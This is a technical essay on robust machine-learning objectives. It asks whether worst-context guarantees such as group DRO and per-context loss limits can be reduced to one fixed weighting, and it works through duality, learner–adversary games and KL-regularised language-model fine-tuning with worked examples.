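# Can worst-case guarantees across deployment contexts be folded into one training objective?

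## The requirement and what it means to reduce it to one objective

A developer trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters until a single number, the training objective, is about as low as it will go. That number is usually the model's average error over a large set of examples. An average is suitable when the developer cares about total error. It is less suitable when the model has to work for patients in several hospitals, or for speakers with different accents, because the average can be low even if the model fails in one hospital or for one accent. The question is whether a single number can still capture this stricter requirement, so that ordinary training methods can be used to meet it.

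### Contexts and their losses

A context is the probability distribution of the inputs a model receives in one deployment setting. Papers also call this a group, domain, environment or distribution. A loss is a number that measures how bad one output is. The context loss, L_i, is the model's expected loss on a random input from context i, and the worst-context loss is the largest L_i.

Choosing a speech recogniser by its average error rate, for example, can mean choosing the one that is much worse for some speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on a public collection of recorded sentences. They used the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Over the whole test set, which includes more than the study's six accent groups, Whisper-large-v3,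 a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a rate of 10.96%, against 12.59% for the smaller Whisper-medium. On Indian-accented speech, the worst accent for both, the rate was 19.0% for large-v3 and 13.2% for medium. About half of large-v3's errors on that accent were extra words that no speaker had said.

The two goals don't always conflict. Canary-Qwen-2.5B had the lowest overall error rate of the nine models, 7.72%, and its error rate on its worst accent, 8.0%, tied for the lowest worst-accent rate.

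Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average loss over the training data. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write the corresponding population loss as a weighted sum of group losses, where each weight is the group's share of the population. So ERM already weights each context by its share of the training data, which depends on how the data were collected. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that in medical data these shares can depend on how often doctors ordered each combination of tests, and that they may change as clinical practice changes.

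A developer can also set the weights on purpose, for instance by giving every context the same total weight. Any objective of the form Σ w_i L_i is a fixed weighting if the weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and stay constant during training.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst-context loss instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the broader aim of protecting against every possible mixture of the contexts, but this leads to the same objective. The loss on a mixture is an average of context losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture puts all its weight on one context. A model with a worst-context loss of 0.2 therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.2 however its users divide among the contexts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven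 Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same definition to language models, grouping prompts by difficulty.

A randomised model is a probability distribution over models. The system draws one model from it for each prediction. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised model's loss in a group as the expected loss over that random draw.

Three imaginary models in two contexts are enough to show most of the difficulties:

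| Model | Loss in context 1 | Loss in context 2 | Worst-context loss | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A is perfect in context 1 and useless in context 2, B is the reverse, and C is mediocre in both. C is the minimax solution among the three because its worst-context loss is the smallest. With equal weights, A and B each have a lower average loss than C, and no other fixed weighting selects C either. A randomised model that tosses a fair coin between A and B has an expected loss of 0.5 in each context.

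### As good as possible, or good enough

Performing acceptably in every context is different from performing as well as possible in the worst context, though the two are easy to confuse. The threshold requirement sets a limit c_i for each context and requires L_i to stay at or below it. The minimax solution is only the model whose worst failure is least bad, and that failure may still be terrible if every available model fails badly somewhere.

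A small shift turns the threshold requirement into a minimax problem. A model meets every limit exactly when none of the differences L_i − c_i is positive, which is to say when the largest of them is at most zero. So, provided that some allowed model attains the minimum, an acceptable model exists exactly when

min over models of max_i (L_i − c_i) ≤ 0.

Słowik and Bottou (2021) study this shifted problem in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* and call it calibrated DRO. In their view, choosing the constants means deciding what counts as an acceptable outcome, and that decision can be controversial and cannot be derived from the mathematics.

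In the table, with a limit of 0.7 in both contexts, the largest difference is 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.1 for C, so only C passes. If both limits drop to 0.5, C's largest difference rises to 0.1 and none of the three passes, although C is still the minimax solution. A developer who cares a great deal about context 1 and hardly at all about context 2 might instead set limits of 0.1 and 1. A then passes with a largest difference of exactly 0, while C fails with 0.5. With equal limits, the minimax solution passes if any model does, but unequal limits can rule it out and let in a model with a much higher worst-context loss.

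Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a good case for writing the limits down. They argue that anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, whereas a weight in an objective sets no level to check against. Loosening a limit visibly changes the requirement, but lowering a weight looks like tuning a training setting. In their example, a language model that must never produce unsafe responses ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, a trade that nobody wrote down. Their argument is about accountability, not about which training method will get a model under the limits.

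Limits also allow for other goals. Diana and colleagues study both minimising the largest group error and minimising overall error while keeping every group error below a bound. They note that there may be many minimax solutions with different overall errors, and that loosening the bound slightly can sometimes greatly reduce overall error.

The pure minimax solution can perform much worse outside the worst case. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. ERM therefore makes fewer mistakes overall whenever the majority is more than about 63% of the population. Whether DRO's tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad 58% is, which a limit would specify.

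Both requirements apply to expected loss within a context, not to the loss on any particular input. A context loss of 0.05 might mean a small error in every output or total failure on one input in twenty. In the speech study, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", and a bound on the average error for Indian-accented speech would not rule out such a mistake.

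Some researchers do pursue the stronger guarantee. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) train models under a bound on the loss of each training sample. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) develops a learning theory for pointwise constraints, which the learner must satisfy while also reaching a low average loss. A developer who stays with contexts can get somewhat closer to this guarantee by dividing them more finely, though each context then has fewer examples.

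### Why the maximum is not an average over examples

A fixed weighting makes training convenient because the whole objective is the average loss on one mixed dataset. If we pick context i with probability w_i and draw a random example from it, the expected loss is Σ w_i L_i. The gradient from that single example, which determines how to adjust the parameters, is therefore correct on average.

The worst-context loss can't be written as a weighted sum of the context losses with fixed weights. Suppose that some weights w_1 and w_2 reproduced it for every model in the table. A's weighted loss is w_2 and its worst-context loss is 1, so w_2 would have to be 1. By the same reasoning from B, w_1 would have to be 1. The weights would then add up to 2, and even if we allowed that, C would score 1.2 when its worst-context loss is 0.6. The worst context is context 2 for A and context 1 for B, so a dataset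 that mixes the contexts in fixed proportions can't reproduce the worst-context loss for both models.

Estimating the maximum from samples is also awkward, because the estimate is biased upward. Suppose a model errs on half the inputs in each of two contexts, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Its worst-context loss is 0.5. But if we draw one example from each context and take the larger loss, the result is 1 unless the model gets both right, so it averages 0.75. Larger samples shrink this bias but don't remove it. Sagawa and colleagues ran into a related problem with one standard reformulation of group DRO, where a maximum over *expected* losses makes it hard to get an unbiased gradient estimate.

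### What "reduces" can mean

In the weakest sense, the requirement always reduces to one objective. The quantity max_i (L_i − c_i) is a single number for each model, and it is at most zero exactly when the model is acceptable. This is close to trivial, because any requirement can be turned into a single number by scoring acceptable models 0 and all others 1, and the disputes are about stronger claims.

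One such claim is that some fixed weighting has the wanted model among its minimisers. Positive theorems tend to take this form. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, prove that such weights exist for the minimax solution when the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the set of allowed models is too. But other models may also be minimisers, so training may not find the wanted one. Suppose C's losses were 0.5 and 0.5. Equal weights would then give A, B and C the same score of 0.5, so all three would be minimisers, even though A and B each fail completely in one context. The objective would not favour C over them.

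A developer wants to know that *every* minimiser of the weighted objective is acceptable, because then it doesn't matter which one training finds. Knowing that some minimiser is acceptable is enough if the objective has only one, as it does when it is strictly convex. For large neural networks, there is no guarantee that the minimiser is unique.

Even this is a claim about exact minimisers, which training on a complicated task seldom reaches. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward at each step and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. For them, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does, including the mediocre ones that training may produce. If the task is to do well in the worst context, a policy with a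 better worst case must always have a higher expected reward. They also consider a weaker standard, that the wanted policy be optimal, and find it nearly trivial because any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward.

A threshold requirement only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it doesn't fully rank them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats that case separately, as a "set of acceptable policies". On its strict reading, all acceptable policies must have the same optimal value. On a looser one, their values may differ, as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. The looser reading seems closer to what a developer means by a limit.

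A proof that suitable weights exist is thus compatible with a proof that no reward reproduces the ranking. Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature is between compatible results like these, and some of it is real.

### Four views

The most optimistic view is that one fixed weighting of the contexts is enough, if the developer can find the right weights. Other researchers hold that the weights must keep changing during training, as in the game that Diana and colleagues set up between a learner, which fits a model to the current weights, and a regulator, which raises the weights of groups with high error. Skalse and Abate's results support a third view, that no single reward can express the requirement except in special cases. The last view is that generalisation from training examples to new ones matters more than the objective. A result in its favour comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues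 (2022), who prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, models with far more parameters than training examples end up close to the ERM solution whether the weights stay fixed or change.

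## The view that one fixed weighting of the contexts is enough

The case for a fixed weighting is easiest to see geometrically. Each allowed model is a point whose coordinates are its context losses, and these points make up the achievable set. With two contexts, the set lies in a plane, and all points with the same weighted loss w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the weighted loss means moving that line towards lower losses until it just touches the set.

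Let v be the smallest worst-context loss that any allowed model attains. No achievable point lies in the quadrant where both losses are below v. If the set of achievable points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, then a straight line separates it from that quadrant. The slope of this line gives the weights. Every model has a weighted loss of at least v, and the minimax solution has a weighted loss of at most v because none of its context losses exceeds v. So the minimax solution minimises the weighted loss. With more than two contexts, a hyperplane replaces the line.

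Only the contexts in which the minimax solution's loss is highest can have positive weight. Its weighted loss is exactly v, which is also its highest loss in any context, so any context in which its loss is below v must have weight zero.

Convex losses and a convex model family are enough for this. If the midpoint of two allowed parameter settings is also allowed, and each loss is a convex function of the parameters, then the midpoint model's loss in every context is no higher than the average of the two models' losses there. The set of achievable losses may still be a nonconvex curve, but it becomes convex once we add every point that is at least as bad as some achievable point in every context, which can't lower the minimum. The same reasoning applies with the inequalities reversed to an agent that maximises returns, if the returns are concave in its policy.

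Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version in their Proposition 1. They assume that the loss on each example is continuous and convex in the parameters θ, that the allowed parameters form a convex, closed and bounded set, and that the possible deployment distributions form a convex, compact set. If θ* minimises the worst-case loss, then it also minimises the expected loss under some distribution Q* in that set of deployment distributions. In group DRO, Q* is a mixture of the contexts, and its proportions are the weights.

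The proof rests on swapping a minimum and a maximum. Write h(θ, Q) for the expected loss of model θ on distribution Q. Under the assumptions above,

min_θ max_Q h(θ, Q) = max_Q min_θ h(θ, Q).

On the left, the developer commits to a model and then faces the worst distribution for it. On the right, the distribution comes first and the developer fits a model to it. Let Q* be a distribution that attains the maximum on the right. Then

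min_θ h(θ, Q*) ≤ h(θ*, Q*) ≤ max_Q h(θ*, Q).

The first and last quantities in this chain are equal by the preceding equation, so all three are equal. The first equality means that θ* minimises the loss on Q*.

### Finding the weights

A model with one parameter shows what this does and doesn't give the developer. Let L_1 = θ² and L_2 = 2(θ − 1)². Context 1 favours θ = 0, context 2 favours θ = 1, and mistakes in context 2 cost twice as much. The larger loss is smallest where the two are equal, at θ = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, and both losses there are about 0.343. If context 1 has weight w and context 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss has its minimum at θ = 2(1 − w)/(2 − w):

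| Weight on context 1 | Fitted θ | L_1 | L_2 | Worst-context loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.041 | 0.735 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.267 |

Weights of 0.586 and 0.414 recover the minimax solution exactly. Equal weights miss it, with a worst-context loss of 0.444.

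The last column is the dual function, the lowest weighted loss any model can reach at the given weights. Its maximum, reached at the right weights, is the minimax value. Finding those weights therefore means solving a second optimisation problem, the dual problem, in which each evaluation requires fitting a model. Sagawa and colleagues also conclude that reweighting is no easier to carry out than group DRO, because the right weights depend on the solution.

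The dual is useful even before anyone has solved it. Since a weighted loss never exceeds the worst-context loss, its minimum at *any* weights is a lower bound on the minimax value. In the example, equal weights show that no model can get its worst-context loss below 0.333. The fitted model's worst-context loss is 0.444, so it can't be improved by more than 0.111. This only works if training finds the true minimum, which is plausible for a quadratic and much less so for a large network.

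Giving every group equal total weight is a sensible default, but it does not always make the search for weights unnecessary. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO on three classification tasks. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal weights and 91.4% with group DRO. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. But on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, equal weights reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

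I would not read much into the smaller gaps, since group DRO had an extra setting to tune, an allowance for small groups. The MultiNLI result is harder to dismiss. It shows that equal weights, an obvious default, can do worse than no reweighting, but it doesn't refute the view, because other weights might have worked.

### Convexity in predictions and policies

A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the proposition doesn't apply to it directly. A defender of fixed weights can reply by treating the loss as a function of the model's predictions instead. As Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues point out in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022), common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the predictions. And if every bounded prediction function is allowed, the average of any two is allowed too.

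*MixMax* (2024) builds a method on this view. If the model can be any bounded function, minimizing the loss on one fixed mixture of the contexts solves group DRO, provided that the mixture is the one on which the best possible predictor has the highest loss. The best predictor's loss is a concave function of the mixture weights, so a search for those weights can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

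A single question whose answer is always yes in context 1 and always no in context 2 shows why the hardest mixture is the right one. The model answers yes with probability p, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If 90% of the training mixture comes from context 1, the best p is 0.9. The average loss is then only 0.325, because context 2, where the loss is 2.303, makes up just 10% of the mixture. An even mixture is the hardest, with an average loss of 0.693 at its best p of 0.5, and the loss is the same in both contexts.

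Given enough data from each context, *MixMax* finds the weights by fitting a separate model to each source, which takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. This is a good answer to the objection that reweighting is no easier than DRO. However, the theorem's assumption about functions doesn't fully hold for real networks. Usually no network of the same size can produce the average of two networks' predictions, so the theorem applies only to the extent that real networks can approximate arbitrary functions.

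Weights of zero are also a problem. The objective ignores any context with no weight, so training may pick a model that does needlessly badly there. Papadaki and colleagues therefore keep every weight above a small positive floor. This makes the problem slightly different from the pure minimax one, since the minimax weights can be zero.

Weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine several returns in reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models. Convexity would justify this practice. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every return and better on at least one. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) states that in a convex problem, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the returns. A developer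 who considers only weighted sums in such a problem therefore misses no Pareto optimal policy.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to find the weights when the goal is to maximize the smallest return. The best weighted return that any policy can achieve is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, and its minimum is the best worst-case return. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, the first with returns of 1 and 0 and the second with returns of 0 and 1. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the best weighted return is the larger of the two. Its graph is a V with its lowest point, 0.5, at equal weights. Both actions are optimal at that point, so the weights alone don't specify that the agent should mix them evenly. The third view builds on this gap.

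### What Słowik and Bottou prove about reweighted data

Słowik and Bottou study how far the equivalence between group DRO and ordinary training on a suitably reweighted dataset holds when the losses are not convex. They prove a theorem in each direction.

The first theorem concerns a local minimum of group DRO, a model that no small change improves. If the context losses are differentiable there, some mixture of the contexts has zero gradient at that model. If no weighted average of the context gradients were zero, some direction would lower every context loss at once. A small step in that direction would lower the largest loss, so the model would not be a local minimum. In the quadratic example, the gradients at θ = 0.586 are 1.172 and −1.657, and the weights 0.586 and 0.414 make them cancel.

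The converse theorem concerns calibrated DRO, which minimises the largest gap L_i − c_i between a context's loss L_i and its limit c_i. If a model is a local minimum of a fixed weighting, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem whose limits are the model's own context losses. Otherwise some nearby model would have a lower loss in every context, and so a lower weighted loss.

Given the threshold requirement, choosing weights therefore means implicitly setting a limit for each context. In the quadratic example, equal weights give the solution for limits of 0.444 and 0.222, but a developer who wants limits of 0.25 and 0.5 needs weights of 2/3 and 1/3. In the convex case, lowering a context's limit has the same effect as raising its weight. Słowik and Bottou conclude that no training set is robust for every purpose, because the right mixture depends on which losses count as acceptable.

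There is a gap between the two theorems, because the first guarantees only a point where the weighted loss has zero gradient. Without convexity, that point can be a local maximum, and ordinary training would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou construct such a case from two S-shaped curves. They doubt that it matters much for large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly flat in most directions along the path that training takes. They also observe that the usual DRO algorithms, which alternate between fitting the model and adjusting the weights, would fail to find such a point too. They see no substantial practical difference between running one of these algorithms and training on a well-chosen mixture.

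That is the boldest claim anyone makes for this view, and the support for it is uneven. The theorems are solid, but they hold only locally. Extending them to large networks relies on earlier measurements of curvature and on an assumption about overparametrisation that the two researchers call a "safe bet". Even if they are right, someone still has to choose the mixture.

### A penalty that leaves one optimum

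The view is strongest in the fine-tuning of language models, because of a term that developers usually include for other reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the language model's responses, and training raises the expected score. To keep the model from changing too much, the objective includes a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and reference models give to response y on prompt x. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise.

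Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a policy that blends two others half and half earns the average of their rewards. The KL divergence is strictly convex, so if the two policies differ, the blend pays *less* than the average of their penalties. Reward minus penalty is therefore strictly concave. If two different policies were both optimal, their blend would beat them, which is impossible. So there is exactly one optimal policy, and it has a known form:

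π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

This holds for any reward r, including any weighted sum of rewards. If the policy can assign any probabilities, a weighted objective cannot have several optima of which only some are acceptable.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to reduce the computation needed to search for weights. They maximise a helpfulness reward r minus the KL penalty, while requiring the average score g_j for each safety property j to exceed the reference model's average by at least b_j. The same kind of requirement can apply to a context instead of a property if the score counts only prompts from that context.

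Let h_j(x, y) be the amount by which a response's score exceeds the required level, and let λ_j ≥ 0 be the weight on property j. Because the optimal policy for each λ is known, so is the dual function:

D(λ) = β · E_x ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp[(r(x, y) + Σ_j λ_j h_j(x, y))/β].

The expression for D involves only responses from the reference model, so the developer can sample those responses once, score them, and minimise D without training anything. The slope of D in λ_j is the average of h_j under the policy that λ would produce. If that policy would break limit j, the slope is negative and the minimisation raises λ_j. Once D is minimised, the developer trains the language model once, on the fixed reward r + Σ_j λ_j g_j.

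D is convex, and the method recovers the constrained optimum as long as some policy stays strictly within every limit. The optimal weights are unique unless some combination of the safety scores depends only on the prompt. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends the existence result to problems with several rewards and several constraints, and shows that the optimal λ has a finite upper bound.

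The experiments are encouraging but narrow. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model under a single safety constraint, computing λ from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. Across eight margins, the safety gain predicted from the dual was close to the gain measured after training, and the models nearly satisfied the constraint. Each run took about 15 hours on one GPU.

The estimate of λ stabilized at about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because the exponential in D gives most of the influence to a few high-scoring responses, which a small sample can miss. The limits also apply to the scores of a learned safety model, so if that model is wrong, true safety can fall short by an amount that grows with the scoring error and the distance from the reference model.

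### Weights for the worst-off group

The same dual applies to serving several groups whose preferences conflict. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled preferences amounts to a weighted combination of the groups, much as ERM weights contexts by their share of the data. The alternative maximises the smallest of the groups' expected rewards, minus the KL penalty. In the dual, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the right ones minimise D.

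In an appendix, Huang and colleagues propose a shortcut based on the claim that this problem "admits a singleton solution", meaning that the optimal weights fall entirely on one group's reward. If that were true, a developer could compute D for each reward separately and train on the one with the lowest value. They give no proof, and a small example contradicts the claim.

Take one prompt with two possible responses and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. Group 1's reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, group 2's is the reverse, and β = 1. With weight w on group 1,

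D(w) = ln[(e^w + e^(1−w))/2].

This equals 0.5 at w = 0.5 and about 0.62 at w = 0 and w = 1. The minimum is in the middle, so the optimal weights are equal. (Without the penalty this would be the V from the two-action example. The penalty rounds off the point.)

Here, training on group 1's reward alone leaves group 2 worse off than no training would. It raises the probability of the first response to 0.731, which lowers group 2's expected reward to 0.269. After a KL penalty of 0.111, the value for group 2, the worst-off group, is 0.158. The reference model, with no training, gives both groups 0.5.

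Putting all the weight on one group is correct exactly when that group is still the worst off, or tied for worst, under the policy optimised for it alone. This condition is easy to miss because, for a *fixed* policy, the worst weighting does fall on a single group, as the worst mixture of contexts does for a fixed model. But D already includes the policy's response to the weights, so D, though convex, can have its minimum at any weighting. When the condition fails, the developer has to minimise D over all the weightings. The two-stage method can also do this, still without training the language model more than once.

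## The view that the weights must keep changing during training

Training with fixed weights never produces the coin toss between models A and B in the three-model table. Even at equal weights, where the two models tie, training returns only one of them. Changing the weights after every round and keeping the models from all the rounds does produce the coin toss.

### A game between a learner and an adversary

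A model's worst-context loss equals its largest weighted average loss over all choices of context weights, because the average is largest when all the weight is on the worst context. Minimising the worst-context loss is therefore a zero-sum game in which a learner picks a model h to make Σ w_i L_i(h) small and an adversary picks the weights w_i to make it large.

Swapping the minimum and the maximum requires something like convexity when the learner has to commit to one model, but not when it can randomise over models. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities of the models, so, at least with finitely many models, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has the same value whoever moves first.

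Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness*, an earlier version of *Minimax Group Fairness*, play this game with an algorithm called MinimaxFair:

1. Set each context's weight to its share of the training data, so that the first round is ERM.
2. Train a model h_t that minimises the weighted loss at the current weights.
3. Multiply each context's weight by exp(η L_i(h_t)), where η is a step size. The weights grow fastest where the new model does worst.
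4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The output is a randomised model that draws one of the T models with equal probability.

In the three-model table, A has losses of 0 and 1, B has 1 and 0, and C has 0.6 in both contexts. If the weights start equal, η = 1 and ties go to A, round 1 returns A. The update leaves context 1's weight unchanged and multiplies context 2's by e ≈ 2.718, so after rescaling the weights are 0.269 and 0.731. In round 2 the weighted losses are 0.731 for A, 0.269 for B and 0.6 for C, so training returns B. Updating on B's losses returns both weights to 0.5. An equal mixture of A and B has a loss of 0.5 in each context, lower than the 0.6 of C, the single model with the lowest worst-case loss.

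If the game continues, the learner alternates between A and B forever. It never picks C, because the better of A and B always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. After three rounds, the collection of models has average losses of 1/3 and 2/3, and this imbalance shrinks with more rounds. Only the collection as a whole performs well, because the latest model alone always has a worst-context loss of 1.

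### Why the mixture is close to optimal

In online learning, the adversary's "regret" after T rounds is how far its average payoff falls short of what it would have received by putting all its weight on the best single context from the start. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this average shortfall goes to zero as T grows. (For a model, regret instead means its loss in a context minus the lowest loss attainable there.) For losses between 0 and 1 and K contexts, the exponential update can keep the average shortfall below √(ln K / (2T)), whatever models the learner picks.

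That is all the proof needs. Let v be the smallest worst-context loss that any randomised model attains:

- The best randomised model has a loss of at most v in every context, so its weighted loss is at most v at any weights. At least one of the models it draws from does as well as the mixture does. Since the learner minimises the weighted loss, h_t also has a weighted loss of at most v.
- The adversary's average payoff over the T rounds is therefore at most v.
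- The output's loss in a context is the average of the T models' losses there. By the bound on the shortfall, the largest of these averages exceeds the adversary's average payoff by at most ε = √(ln K / 2T).

So the output's worst-context loss is at most v + ε. Solving for T gives ln K/(2ε²) rounds, each of which is a complete training run. For ten contexts, that is about 461 rounds at ε = 0.05 and about 11,500 at ε = 0.01.

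This count assumes equal starting weights, which MinimaxFair doesn't use. If each context's weight starts at its share of the data, the standard analysis replaces ln K with ln(1/p), where p is the smallest share. If p is 1%, the 461 rounds become about 921.

### When the weights settle down

The weights don't oscillate in every problem. In the earlier one-parameter example, with L_1 = θ² and L_2 = 2(θ − 1)², the minimax solution has a loss of 0.343 in both contexts and the right fixed weight on context 1 is 0.586. Starting from equal weights with η = 1, the game goes as follows:

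| Round | Weight on context 1 | Fitted θ | L_1 | L_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.379 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.596 | 0.355 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.338 |

Here the latest model is nearly optimal by itself, and training on the final weights from the start would produce almost the same model. The best model changes smoothly with the weights, whereas in the three-model table it jumps from A to B.

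In convex problems, the game is one way of finding the fixed weights. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that outputs both an averaged model and averaged weights. The paper bounds the gap between that model's worst-context loss and the value of the dual function at those weights, which is the lowest weighted loss that any model reaches there. The gap is at most the sum of the two players' average shortfalls. If it is 0.01, both values are within 0.01 of the minimax value. The disagreement between fixed and changing weights is therefore about non-convex problems, where a mixture of models may do better than any single model.

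### Meeting limits instead of minimising the maximum

The game also handles a threshold requirement with a limit c_i for each context. The adversary updates its weights using L_i − c_i instead of L_i. The training step stays the same, because subtracting constants doesn't change which model minimises a weighted sum. The differences can range from −1 to 1, so the same bound needs up to four times as many rounds. If some randomised model stays under every limit by at least ε, the output meets every limit.

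Such a model may still have a needlessly high average loss. MinimaxFairRelaxed, the second algorithm from Diana and colleagues, minimises the average loss over all the data while keeping every context loss at or below a limit γ. It gives each context k a penalty λ_k that starts at zero, and the learner minimises Σ (p_k + λ_k) L_k, where p_k is the context's share of the data. After each round, the penalty changes according to

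λ_k ← max(λ_k + η(L_k(h_t) − γ), 0).

The algorithm raises the weight of a context that is over the limit and lowers the weight of one that is under it. A context's weight never falls below its share of the data, so no context drops out of the objective entirely, as one can in the pure minimax problem. The algorithm uses one limit for all contexts, though the same update would work with a separate limit for each.

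After enough rounds, the output's average loss is within ε of the best possible, and its loss in each context is at most γ + ε. A developer with a strict limit should therefore set γ slightly below it. The number of rounds proven to be enough is (1/ε² + 2K)²/(4ε²), which is 17.64 million for ten contexts and ε = 0.05. This number is so large mostly because the penalties are allowed to reach 1/ε. Nobody could carry out that many training runs, so the theorem proves convergence but doesn't help decide when to stop.

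Limits are essential for some kinds of error. Diana and colleagues predicted whether people in Florida arrest records would reoffend within two years, and looked at false positives, the people wrongly predicted to reoffend. A classifier that predicts that nobody will reoffend is useless, but it is a minimax solution because it has no false positives in any group. With no limit, the highest false positive rate of any group was about 0.37. Limiting every group's false positive rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and limiting it to 0 gave 0.44.

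### What happens when training is a heuristic

MinimaxFair's proof assumes that the training step finds the true minimum of the weighted loss. Linear regression meets this assumption, so it is a fair test of the theory. Diana and colleagues used it to predict violent crime in 1,594 American communities, grouped by the largest racial group in each. At first the error was highest for plurality-black communities and lowest, at 0.005, for plurality-white ones. The weights then shifted toward the groups with higher error. By the end, the largest group error was just under 0.02, three groups had nearly equal error, and the plurality-white communities were slightly lower.

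The researchers argue that in problems like this at least two groups always tie for worst, because lowering one group's error raises another's. The exception is when a group is so hard to predict that even the best possible model for it leaves it worst off. In that case, no other group needs to match its error.

An experiment on hourly bike rentals in Seoul, grouped by season, compared the minimax solution with one that forces all the errors to be equal. Forcing equality only raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season. In general, if a model gives every group the same error g, its worst-group error is g, so no group in the minimax solution can have an error above g.

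For classification, no efficient method minimises the number of mistakes directly. Diana and colleagues used logistic regression, which minimises a convex substitute, and a "paired regression classifier", which fits two linear regressions to estimate the loss from each answer and picks the answer with the lower estimated loss. They predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would sign up for a deposit, with 12 groups based on occupation. With logistic regression, the game brought the largest group error to 0.22, and some groups were as low as 0.07. With the paired classifier, the same game left every group near 0.29, because the game can't make up for a poor training step.

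The problem shows more directly in a smaller dataset of 395 students, where the overall error and the largest group error often fell together as the game went on. An exact training step would make this impossible, because the first round would already have minimised the overall error. These experiments are a good check on the optimisation, but all the reported errors are on training data.

### Approximate training and neural networks

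Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, replace exact training with a weaker assumption. For any weights, training only has to return a model whose weighted loss is at most α times the minimum. They then play the same game and prove that the mixture's worst-context loss is at most

ατ + √(2 ln m / T),

where m is the number of contexts and τ is the smallest worst-context loss of any single model. The result also holds if τ is the best value for a randomised model. The proof is the earlier one with a factor of α in its first step. If every training run comes within 10% of the best weighted loss, the guarantee weakens by 10% too, and the errors don't accumulate over the rounds.

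This is the best theoretical argument for changing the weights because it doesn't require convexity. α accounts for whatever makes the problem hard. But nobody knows α for a large network, and Chen and colleagues assume that ordinary training achieves some value of it. The output also has to be a mixture, since they prove that finding a single model with a similar guarantee is NP-hard in general.

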